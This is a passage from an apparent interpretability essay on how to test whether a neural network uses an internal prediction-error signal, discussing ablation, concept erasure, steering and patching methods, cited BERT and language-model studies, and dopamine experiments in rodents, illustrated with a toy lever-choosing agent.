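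2. Some effect. Changing the signal changes the output, but possibly for an unrelated reason. Consider again the network with a layer of three numbers, r = 1, V′ = 0.5 and V = 0.8, whose policy keeps going in the same direction if V′ is above 0.4. Deleting the direction of the probe for δ changes these numbers to about 0.77, 0.29 and 1.03. V′ is now below 0.4, so the agent changes direction, although the policy never read δ.
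3. Specific effect. The effect depends on the error and not on something that correlates with it. Suppose the lever agent waits for one step whenever z is above 1. It waits after receiving 7 when its estimate was 5, and after 12 when its estimate was 10, but not after 7 when its estimate was 9. Setting z by hand, with the payout and estimate unchanged, also makes it wait. The agent responds to the error but doesn't correct anything.
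4. Use as error. The signal changes later predictions or choices in the right direction and by an appropriate amount, as when a z of 2 raises the estimate to 5.5 and a z of −2 lowers it to 4.5.

If a network performs worse after a researcher removes a signal, the removal had some effect, but that effect may not be specific to the error. To show that it is, the researcher needs inputs on which the error and its correlates differ, and an intervention that changes the error signal without changing the correlates. To show that the network uses the signal as an error, the researcher must also set the signal to a chosen value and predict the network's next estimate or choice from that value.

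### Hard cases

In a DQN, the training program uses the error δ to correct the network's predictions. This δ is a number in the program's memory, not a signal inside the network. One could argue that the agent should include its training program, just as a brain includes its learning machinery, and this larger system does use an error to correct its predictions. But a probe that decodes δ from the network's activations has still found something that the program never reads. Only an experiment on the network can show whether the network itself uses what the probe decoded.

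A monitor is also outside the network. An engineer could attach a probe to a language model and stop the model whenever the probe reads a large error. A search program could generate several candidate answers and keep the one with the best reading, as researchers have done with units they call "dopamine neurons". The signal then affects what the user sees, but disconnecting the monitor or search program would not change the network's response to any given input. On Millikan's account, a newly attached monitor would not count as a consumer, because neither selection nor learning has fitted the network and the monitor to each other. It could become one if a developer trained the network further with the monitor in place.

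Backup pathways cause a different problem. Suppose the lever agent has a main unit that normally supplies the correction and a backup unit that takes over only when the main unit is silent. Both carry δ. After a payout of 7, with an old estimate of 5 and α at 0.25, the possible interventions have these effects:

| Intervention | Next estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Silence the main unit | 5.5 |
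| Silence the backup unit | 5.5 |
| Silence both | 5 |
| Set the main unit to −2 | 4.5 |
| Set the backup unit to −2 | 5.5 |

A researcher who silences one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent uses neither. Silencing both shows that at least one matters, and setting each to a wrong value shows which one normally controls the agent's behavior. This works only if the backup takes over when the main unit is silent but not when its value is wrong. Harding notes that backup mechanisms can mask the effect of an intervention, and suggests examining how the model's prediction changes at each later layer instead of only at the output.

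Whether the agent uses the backup unit depends on the account. Harding defines use for one input at a time, so the agent uses the backup only on pulls where the main unit fails. In theories like Millikan's, a part can have a function it isn't performing. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. The backup could therefore have the function of correcting estimates even if the main unit never fails.

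A network may also report an error without learning from it. Suppose a language model gives a red card a probability of 1/8, sees a red card, and answers "yes" when asked whether the card was surprising. If lowering an internal surprisal signal changes the answer to "no" while the visible text stays the same, the report depends on the signal. But if the signal has no effect on the probability the model gives to red next time, the model doesn't use it as an error signal. The test needs a deck whose composition the model doesn't know. If the model knows that one card in eight is red, and the dealer returns each card to the deck, a single red card is no reason to change the estimate. The researcher also has to keep the report out of the text the model reads next, because the report could change later predictions even if the signal affects nothing else.

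### Too strict or too lax

Requiring a network to use the signal as an error may seem too strict, because errors in brains do more than correct predictions. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* distinguishes signed errors, which indicate whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, from unsigned errors, which indicate only that it was surprising. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* found that both kinds influenced the learning rate and improved memory for the events. A network could similarly use an error to select what to remember, attend to or report, and that would still seem to count as using the signal.

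The definition already allows for some of this. Suppose a unit carries the unsigned error and raises α from 0.25 to 0.5 when its signal is high. After a payout of 7, the lever agent's estimate rises from 5 to 6 instead of 5.5, and after a payout of 3 it falls to 4 instead of 4.5. The higher signal moves the estimate further toward the actual payout, so the network uses it as an error signal even though the direction of the correction comes from elsewhere. If the signal only improves memory for a surprising pull, or makes a report of it accurate, it has a specific effect but doesn't correct anything. That may be enough for a theory of memory or self-report, but a claim that the network learns from its errors also requires a correction.

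The opposite worry is that a causal effect is too easy to find, since almost any large change to a network's activations will alter its output. Shea makes a similar point about brain lesions, where the physical properties of what carried the representation explain the changed behavior, not the representation's content. This is a good reason to look for a specific effect. A researcher can first check that random changes of the same size don't produce the same result, and then vary the error separately from the reward and the estimates.

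Even an effect with the right direction and proportion can be misleading. Suppose the researcher steers the lever agent along the direction from which its output layer reads the left lever's value. Adding more of this direction raises the estimate by more, as a positive error should, but the agent hasn't corrected anything. Without steering, the value read from this direction doesn't follow δ as an error signal would, because it is 5 before the payout whether the lever then pays 3 or 7. A correction should also outlast the signal that caused it, so the estimate should still be 5.5 after z has returned to 0. If the researcher has only steered what the output layer reads, the estimate will return to 5 when the steering stops. If the researcher has altered the agent's stored estimate, the change will last, and only the comparison with δ can distinguish it from a correction.

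## Removing the signal

The most direct way to test whether a trained network uses a signal is to remove it and see what changes. Researchers call this an ablation or a lesion. They alter the activations while the network runs and leave the weights unchanged. If the agent that chooses between two levers depends on z to correct its estimate, then without z the estimate should stay at 5, even after ten straight payouts of 7. If the estimate still climbs toward 7, something other than z is correcting it.

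### What replaces the signal

A unit always has some activation, so the experimenter has to put another number in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the value from another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation copies the value from an input that differs in a chosen way.
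- Optimal ablation uses a constant tuned to do as little damage as possible.

The meaning of a zero depends on the signal. For a TD error, 0 means that the outcome matched the prediction, and the average is also near 0 if the agent's estimates are accurate. For surprisal, 0 means that the outcome was certain, which is far from average. For a value, 0 means that no future reward is expected, so an agent may act differently because it has a bad forecast rather than no forecast. Resampling keeps the activation in its normal range but supplies false information. If the replacement for z comes from a pull with an error of −1, the lever agent's estimate drops from 5 to 4.75 after a payout that should have raised it.

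Zeroing a component can also cause damage unrelated to the signal. All later layers of a transformer read from the same residual stream, and zeroing even an irrelevant component can push the stream outside the range those layers normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. This required keeping more parts when the others were zeroed than when they were set to their mean values.

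### Projecting out a direction

Often no single unit carries the signal, and a probe finds it as a direction w across many units. The experimenter can remove that direction from the activations h with a projection:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

The fraction measures how much of w the activations contain, and the formula subtracts that amount of w. Afterwards w · h′ is 0 for every input, so the probe can output only its constant. The part of the activations perpendicular to w stays the same.

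A single projection may leave other copies of the signal. Suppose two units both carry an error of 2, and the fitted probe reads only the first. Projecting out the probe's direction turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), and a new probe can still read the error from the second unit. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by repeatedly fitting a probe to what is left and projecting out its direction, until no new probe does noticeably better than guessing.

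### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what BERT relies on by using INLP to remove a grammatical property from its last layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

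| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

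The rank correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property hurt word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.87). That is weak evidence either way, because there were only six properties and the number of directions removed varied widely among them. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last.

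*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tests BERT on a task that requires knowing whether a noun is singular or plural. Given a sentence about a boy who holds some keys, with the verb hidden, the model has to prefer "goes" to "go". Linear probes recovered the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. Removing that information from the noun lowered accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points up to layer 6, 9 points at layer 7, 4 at layer 8, and nothing from layer 9 on. Removing it at the hidden verb's position reduced accuracy by at most 4 points up to layer 8, then by 9 points at layer 9 and 23 to 33 points in the last three layers. From layer 9 on, number could still be decoded at the noun, but the model no longer used it there because the information had moved to the verb's position.

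Lasri and colleagues also used a stronger control than random directions. Accuracy barely changed when they removed the directions fitted to verbs from the noun, or the reverse. Those directions encode the same property and come from the same procedure, so the procedure itself probably did not cause the damage.

### More precise removal

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions deletes much besides grammar. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties with two gentler methods. For each category, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all the other categories to that category's average. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. Both methods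 needed only 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties, while INLP needed 779, 765 and 240 this time.

BERT's word accuracy was 79.5% after mean projection removed grammatical relations, 65.4% after it removed fine parts of speech and 86.9% after it removed coarse ones. With LEACE, the accuracies were 86.8%, 71.0% and 90.2%, in the same order. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94% in every case. So BERT does seem to use all three properties, but removing grammatical relations lowers its accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 points, whereas the original experiment had suggested a drop of 87.

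With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions for two of the three properties, which would usually mean there is no evidence that the network uses them. The control was partly at fault, because random directions almost never overlap as INLP's do. 779 random directions are enough to span all 768 dimensions, so removing them must have wiped out the activations entirely. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only single runs. They could not get the phrase-boundary data, so nobody has checked the phrase-boundary result with the newer methods.

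### A false positive in the three-number network

Precise removal of δ can still mislead, as it does in the three-number network, whose policy reads only V′. With r, V′ and V at 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and probe weights w = (1, 0.9, −1), w · h is 0.65 and w · w is 2.81. The projection subtracts 0.65 / 2.81, or about 0.23, times w:

- r: 1 − 0.23 × 1 ≈ 0.77
- V′: 0.5 − 0.23 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29
- V: 0.8 + 0.23 × 1 ≈ 1.03

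The probe now reads 0, as intended, but V′ has dropped below the policy's threshold of 0.4, so the agent turns. A researcher could mistake the turn for evidence that the network uses δ.

A control that uses random directions would not reliably expose the mistake. The projection moved the activations by about 0.39. In three dimensions, about 37% of random moves of that length would also bring V′ down to 0.4 or lower, which ought to make the researcher suspicious. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random move of the same length would typically shift V′ by about 0.014, so the agent would almost never turn and the false result would pass the control.

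A better control uses the fact that there are many ways to bring δ to 0. The researcher can change one ingredient at a time and leave the other two alone:

| Change that brings δ to 0 | Policy that reads V′ | Policy that reads δ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower r from 1 to 0.35 | keeps going | turns |
| Raise V from 0.8 to 1.45 | keeps going | turns |
| Lower V′ from 0.5 to −0.22 | turns | turns |

The second policy keeps going only if δ is above 0.2. It responds the same way to all three changes because it receives the same δ each time. In a large network, the researcher would move the activations along the directions that encode r, V and V′, if probes can separate them.

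Language researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) includes a proof that removing a concept by projecting out a probe's direction can fail. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example in which a verb's identity nearly always reveals whether it is singular or plural. Deleting the direction for number leaves the verb's identity, from which number is easy to guess, so deleting every trace of number requires deleting the verb's identity too. Similarly, in any task where reward and δ are correlated, erasing every trace of δ requires erasing information about reward.

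### Removal that misses the signal

The opposite mistake is to see no damage after removing the signal and conclude that the network doesn't use it. The lever agent's backup unit could lead to this mistake. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against the same inference in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The removal may also be incomplete. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked several methods on BERT's last layer with a second set of probes that were not used in the removal. They scored completeness, which is 1 if the new probes can no longer distinguish singular from plural, and selectivity, which is 1 if their readings of another property don't change. INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. A related method, which pushes the activations from singular toward plural or the reverse instead of erasing the distinction,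 scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure did badly because every English noun has a grammatical number, so the erased activations don't correspond to any possible sentence. Prediction errors may be easier to erase in this respect, since an error of 0 occurs ordinarily, whenever an outcome exactly matches the prediction.

Later layers may restore a signal even after it has been completely removed at one layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Removal from the later layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. INLP removes only what linear probes can read, so later layers could recompute the part of speech from what remained. A transformer could similarly recompute an error if attention brought the reward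 and the old value from another token's stream.

Information can also take several routes. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the noun so that information could no longer pass from it to other words. Blocking it at any single layer had almost no effect, but blocking it from layer 2 to layer 8 reduced accuracy by up to about 40 points.

Some networks compensate when a component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in models of various sizes and families. Researchers measure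 the repair by comparing what a head adds directly to the score of the correct token with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head contributes 1 and the score falls by only 0.4, the rest of the network has supplied 0.6. The repair was rarely complete, but because of it, a small loss of performance can hide a large contribution.

The obvious remedy is to remove the signal at several layers and positions together, then fit new probes downstream to check that it hasn't come back. But each extra removal raises the risk of damaging something else.

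### Damage without specificity

A drop in performance doesn't show that the effect is specific. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for specificity in five language models, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each task they identified the circuit, the set of parts that seemed most responsible for the model's answers, and zeroed it. For most tasks this lowered performance more than zeroing a random set with the same number and types of parts, so the circuits were necessary by the usual standard.

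They then zeroed the circuits of the other tasks. When the parts were whole attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, the non-linear layers between attention layers, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered performance on it by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's circuit. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. When the parts were single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, although the circuits then varied a lot from one example to the next. These gaps come from one of the two methods they used to find circuits. The other method gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Using means instead of zeros did not change the conclusions.

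Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the effect of a removal on the target behavior by the sum of its effects on all the behaviors tested. If removing a unit lowers performance by 10 points on a learning task and by 2 and 3 points on two other tasks, the specificity score is 10/15, or 0.67. If it lowers performance by 10 points on all three, the score is 0.33, and the researcher has found a unit that all three tasks depend on.

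One especially useful control for an error signal is to remove other units from the same layer whose activity has a similar average and spread, and whose outgoing connections are about as strong. Li and Subramani matched their random sets for number and type but not for activity, and removing a more active unit can do more damage whatever it encodes. Repeating the control with many matched sets shows how unusual the damage from removing the error signal is.

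Another control removes only the reward or only a value. If that does as much harm as removing δ, the network may need the reward or value itself rather than the comparison between them.

Another useful control is a task that needs no learning. Suppose the lever agent picks the better lever 85% of the time when it has to learn the payouts, and 98% of the time when a sign displays them. If removing the signal lowers these figures to 55% and 97%, it has damaged learning but not the ability to see, compare and choose. If it lowers them to 55% and 60%, the damage is general. The first pattern could also come from memory loss, since an agent that forgets every payout can't learn from them. A third task, such as pulling whichever lever lit up a few steps ago, would test for that. Mistakes after the payouts change also help identify the damage, because an agent without its error signal should stick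 to its old estimates, whereas one with scrambled activations should choose erratically. Lesions of TD latents and value neurons in language models need the same controls.

### Lesions and retraining

In machine-learning papers, "ablation" also means training a new network from scratch without some component and comparing its performance with the original's. This tests whether the component helps a network learn, whereas a lesion tests whether an already trained network depends on it.

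Lesioning a trained network and training a new one without the component can give opposite results. A lesion of z might stop the lever agent from learning, which would show that the agent used z, even if a new agent trained without that unit did just as well by learning to make the correction through other units. Conversely, a component might speed up early training and then fall out of use. A lesion of the finished network would then have no effect, but a network trained without the component would end up worse. Comparing agents trained with and without their own prediction error as an input therefore tests whether the input helps training, but showing what a trained agent does with that input requires a lesion or a similar intervention.

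Elazar and colleagues wanted to study the original BERT, so they avoided a common way of removing information that would have meant retraining it. However, they did some retraining in one control, which checked that they had removed only the intended property. They gave the property's correct labels back to the model and trained a new output layer to use them. Accuracy after removing coarse parts of speech rose from 62% to 97%, which suggests that little else was missing. For grammatical relations it reached only 74%, so INLP had removed other information too. Accuracy also rose to 97% for phrase boundaries, even though removing them had done no harm, because the new output layer had learned to exploit the labels. Canby and colleagues also distinguish properties that a model already uses from those it can learn to use with further training.

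## Changing the signal and predicting what the network learns next

Removal tests a signal at only one value. If the lever agent stops learning when a researcher sets z to 0, the cause could be the missing error or general damage. Setting z to other values lets the researcher predict much more specifically how far the agent's next estimate will move, and in which direction. Damage is unlikely to raise the estimate by 0.25 after a small positive change to z and lower it by 0.25 after an equal negative change.

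### Steering, clamping and patching

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed amount to whatever the signal already is. If a probe with weights w reads the signal from the activations h, then

h′ = h + (c / w · w) w

raises the reading by exactly c on every input. Clamping instead holds the reading at a chosen value z*, whatever the input:

h′ = h + ((z* − w · h) / w · w) w

Projecting out a direction is the same as clamping its reading at 0. Adding to the signal still lets it vary with the outcome, but clamping holds it fixed. With z clamped at 2, the lever agent's estimate should rise from 5 to 5.5 whether the lever pays 3, 5 or 7. If the estimate is still higher after a payout of 7 than after a payout of 3, information about the payout is reaching it by another route.

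Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the agent expects 5 and receives 7, so that z is 2. If the researcher replaces this z with the −2 from a run in which the agent expected 9 and received 7, the next estimate should drop to 4.5. Copying z from a run in which the agent expected 1 and received 3 should change nothing, because the error there was also 2. If z carried the payout instead of the error, the first copy would have no effect and the second would lower the estimate. With patching, the researcher also doesn't have to guess which values are realistic, because the network produced the copied value itself.

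### How far the estimate should move

If the agent updates its estimate by αδ, adding c to the error at the moment of the outcome gives

V_new = V + α(δ + c) = (V + αδ) + αc

Adding c to z shifts the new estimate by αc, whatever the payout. If α is 0.25, adding 1 to z after a payout of 7 should give an estimate of 5.75 instead of 5.5, and subtracting 1 should give 5.25.

Often a researcher can observe only the agent's choices. Many agents choose by a softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(βV), where β sets how closely choices follow the estimates. With two levers, the log-odds of choosing left (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of choosing right) are β(V_left − V_right). The added error should therefore shift them by βαc. Let β be 2 and the estimate for the right lever 5.5, so that without steering the agent is indifferent:

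| Added to the error (c) | Next estimate for left | Log-odds of left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.25 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 5.75 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 73% |

Log-odds are a better measure than probabilities here, because a shift of 0.5 in log-odds would raise an agent's probability of choosing left from 95% to only 97%.

The researcher can estimate α and β beforehand from ordinary play, which leaves nothing to adjust afterwards. If a natural error of 2 raises the estimate by 0.5, an artificial error of 2 should add another 0.5. The rule also predicts that the effect fades as each later pull of the same lever corrects part of the mistake. With the same payouts, an initial shift of 0.25 shrinks to about 0.19 after one more pull and 0.14 after two. The shift shouldn't shrink while the agent pulls the other lever.

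### Equal changes to the error

In the lever game, δ is r − V, so raising r by 0.2 and lowering V by 0.2 both raise δ by 0.2. A part of the network that uses only δ should respond identically to both changes, while one that uses reward instead will respond only to the change in r.

| Change | Effect on δ | Consumer of δ | Consumer of reward | Consumer of old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise r by 0.2 | +0.2 | responds | responds | no response |
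| Lower V by 0.2 | +0.2 | responds equally | no response | responds |
| Raise both by 0.2 | 0 | no response | responds | responds |

In tasks with several steps, raising the next state's value by 0.2/γ should have the same effect as the first two changes.

The test has to compare updates, not final estimates. With a payout of 7.2, the agent raises its estimate by 0.55, from 5 to 5.55. With a payout of 7 and an old estimate of 4.8, it also adds 0.55 but ends at 5.35. A researcher who compared only the final estimates would think the agent had failed the test.

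A researcher can make either change without touching the activations, by setting the payout to 7.2 or by choosing earlier payouts that leave the estimate at 4.8. This shows whether the agent's learning follows the error, but not whether z supplies that error. To test that, the researcher can repeat both changes with z clamped at 2. If the error affects learning only through z, the extra 0.05 should disappear in both cases.

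### Timing

An error signal should act when the outcome arrives and change what the agent does later. If the researcher adds to z just before a choice, the agent may pull the left lever more often without having learned anything about it. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) concluded from data analysis and modeling that dopamine changes animals' responses both directly and through learning. To test for learning, the researcher therefore has to steer only when the outcome arrives, then stop and measure later choices.

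Stopping the push is less decisive in a transformer, because attention at a later token can still read the altered activations of an earlier one. A useful extra check is to vary which lever the agent has just pulled. The same push to z should favor the left lever after a left pull and the right lever after a right pull. If the push simply makes the network output "left", it will favor left in both cases.

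### The dopamine blocking experiment

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind on rats. It used blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward. Rats learned over 14 or 15 sessions that they could get sugar water during a certain sound. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the reward stayed the same. Since the sound already predicted the sugar water, getting it should have produced almost no error and taught the rats almost nothing about the light. The researchers first tested this without any stimulation, and these rats did respond less to the light alone than rats for which the sound was also new when the light was introduced.

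They then supplied the missing error in new rats. Dopamine neurons in these rats' ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, carried a protein that makes neurons fire in response to light. During the four days with both cues, a laser stimulated these neurons for one second each time sugar arrived. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but received the pulses between trials.

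A day later, the researchers presented the flashing light alone, without sugar or stimulation. On the first trial, the rats stimulated at the time of reward spent more time at the reward port than either control group. Across all three trials, the difference between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Stimulation also counteracted a negative error. When the researchers withheld expected sugar, rats stimulated at that moment kept responding to the cue more than the controls did. The difference persisted the next day, without stimulation.

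The day's delay makes a direct effect on behavior an unlikely explanation, and the group stimulated between trials shows that the timing mattered. The effect was also in the direction expected from an added positive error. But the blocking experiment used only one dose, so it didn't test whether a larger signal produces proportionally more learning.

One rival explanation is that stimulation made the sugar more rewarding. Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two equally liked flavors and found no change in the rats' preference. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the same explanation by stimulating rats when food arrived in both phases. If stimulation were an extra reward, the rats would come to expect it in the first phase, and they would learn nothing from it about a cue added in the second. They learned about the new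 cue anyway, while three comparison groups showed blocking.

Usypchuk and colleagues conclude that stimulation acts as an error and not as a reward. This conclusion depends on how stimulation changes the error. If it adds a constant c to the error δ on every trial, the effect is mathematically the same as adding c to the reward r. The estimate settles at r + c, where a natural error of −c cancels the addition, and a new cue then gains no value. If stimulation instead clamps the error at a positive value, learning continues whatever the animal expects. The result therefore fits a clamp better than an added constant.

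The size of the stimulation also mattered. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, matched stimulation to the dopamine response that a natural reward produced in their mice. After five sessions in which a flash of light preceded stimulation of about that size, the flash evoked no dopamine response. The flash did evoke one when the stimulation was about five times as large as a natural response.

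In a second experiment, the researchers roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to reward, but only on trials when a mouse had already licked in anticipation. These mice ended up licking less in anticipation than mice stimulated only on trials without such licking. If the stimulation had acted as a positive error, it should have strengthened the licking. When the researchers used a much larger stimulation on trials with anticipatory licking, licking increased. They conclude that dopamine at natural levels sets how much an animal learns from an error computed elsewhere, and that only the oversized dose acted as an error. The groups had four to six mice each, but the reversal is a strong reason to be cautious about large interventions.

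The lever agent shows how to separate the two roles. Adding 2 to the error raises the next estimate by 0.5 after any payout, whereas doubling α raises it further after a good payout and lowers it further after a bad one. An experimenter who intervenes only after good payouts can't distinguish the two changes, because both raise the estimate.

Researchers still dispute the role of dopamine. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which stimulation helped rats associate cues with later events without giving the cues value of their own. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, argue that the signals reflect behavior during the task instead of learning. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine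 circuit*, describes recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory that support the prediction-error account. Input from the striatum excited dopamine neurons and then, after a delay, inhibited them, which approximately subtracts the recent past from the present, as a TD error requires. The blocking design is useful for testing networks whichever account of dopamine is right.

### Blocking in a network that learns in context

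A researcher can apply the same procedure to a network with fixed weights, within one input sequence. Suppose a language model's input is a record of a game in which a blue card earns 10 points every round. The record then shows the blue card together with a square, and the pair also earns 10. The researcher adds 2 to the candidate error signal at the token that gives the pair's score. Later the square appears alone, without steering, and the researcher records the score that the model predicts for it.

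If the model sums the values of the cues shown and updates each with an α of 0.25, one steered round should raise the square's value from 0 to 0.5. More rounds should bring it toward 1, because the blue card's value also rises and the pair's predicted payout approaches 12. Clamping the error at 2 should instead add 0.5 to the square's value every round.

The model must first show blocking without steering. It might instead treat the pair as a new object or copy the most recent payout, which would leave the experiment without a baseline. The controls are adapted from the rat experiment. One applies the same push at tokens between rounds, and the other applies a push of equal size in an unrelated direction at the payout. A researcher can also repeat the test with several push sizes in both the positive and negative directions, which the blocking experiment in rats did not do.

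### Directions that decode and directions that steer

A failed test may mean only that the researcher pushed the activity in the wrong direction. Consider two units, one carrying δ + n and the other carrying n, where n is a fluctuation unrelated to the error. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers δ exactly. But when δ rises naturally, only the first unit changes. If the update depends only on that unit, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction produces 0.71 of the intended change and also disturbs anything that depends on the second unit.

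Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions between two endpoints. The first endpoint is suited to decoding and corrects for variation within each class, as the subtraction above does. The second is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers. To compare the directions, they set the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

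The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best along directions closer to the mean difference, for both truthfulness and sentiment and in all three models. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, it moved them about as much, so the gap depends on the concept.

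For δ, the mean difference between high-error and low-error activations also contains reward, because outcomes with a large positive error usually have large rewards. Comparing only outcomes with equal rewards removes this, but then the high-error cases are those with low expectations, so the direction contains old value instead. The researcher still needs the equal-change test, whichever way they found the direction.

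A direction's immediate effect on the output is also a poor guide to whether it changes what the network learns. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 concepts, relates the success of steering to how well a direction lines up with the weights that produce the model's output. An error signal need not line up with those weights, because its effect should come on a later round. Choosing the direction with the strongest immediate effect therefore favors directions that change the current output over those that change what the model learns.

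### Activations that never occur naturally

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions about how a model's weights are initialized, adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt produces. This holds for random vectors and mean differences.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how changing a network's activations can mislead. In one example, a small network receives four numbers and answers A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Its output is zero for every natural input of either class. The class-A input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 0, and the class-B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives −1, which becomes 0. Adding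 the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), turns that class-B input into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now answers A, as intended, but only because the third unit outputs 0.5. When the researcher moves the activation back into the range of natural class-A inputs, the answer no longer changes.

Grant and colleagues found that all three common methods they tried, including patching, measurably shifted activations away from natural ones. They don't regard every shift as harmful, because the unnatural part can't affect the answer if the later layers don't respond to it.

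Patching along a fitted direction carries a further risk, described in earlier work by Makelov and colleagues. For example, one unit in the lever agent might carry δ but have no outgoing connections, while another is always 0 but would change the estimate by α times its value if it were active. Neither is a working error signal, but a search for a direction that both follows δ and affects the estimate could settle on an equal mix of the two. Patching that direction from a run with an error of −2 into one with an error of 2 changes the pair from (2, 0) to (0, −2). The second unit is now active and lowers the estimate by 0.5. This change has the right sign and size, so the network appears to use the error. Patching each unit separately reveals the mistake, because neither has any effect alone.

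The path between two natural activations can also be curved, so a straight push between them passes through activations the network doesn't normally produce. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example close to value learning, in which researchers tried to shift the distribution a language model had inferred. Steering in a straight line produced predictions that did not match the target distribution, while following the curve of the natural activations kept them much closer to it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same contrast.

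### Keeping the intervention realistic

The easiest precaution is to keep the altered signal within its natural range. If z lies between −3 and 3 in ordinary play, setting it to 20 reveals little about what it normally does. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply activations by as much as 15. Researchers who clamp TD-related latents in a model such as Llama must also choose how much to change them. Several small changes are more informative than one large one, because researchers can check whether the effect grows in proportion to the change and reverses with its sign, as it should.

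Steering along random directions of equal size shows how much effect any disturbance would have. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. So some of the apparent effect came from answers that almost any disturbance would have changed, and an agent nearly indifferent between two levers could be just as easy to sway. As with removal, changes along the directions for reward and value are a stricter control.

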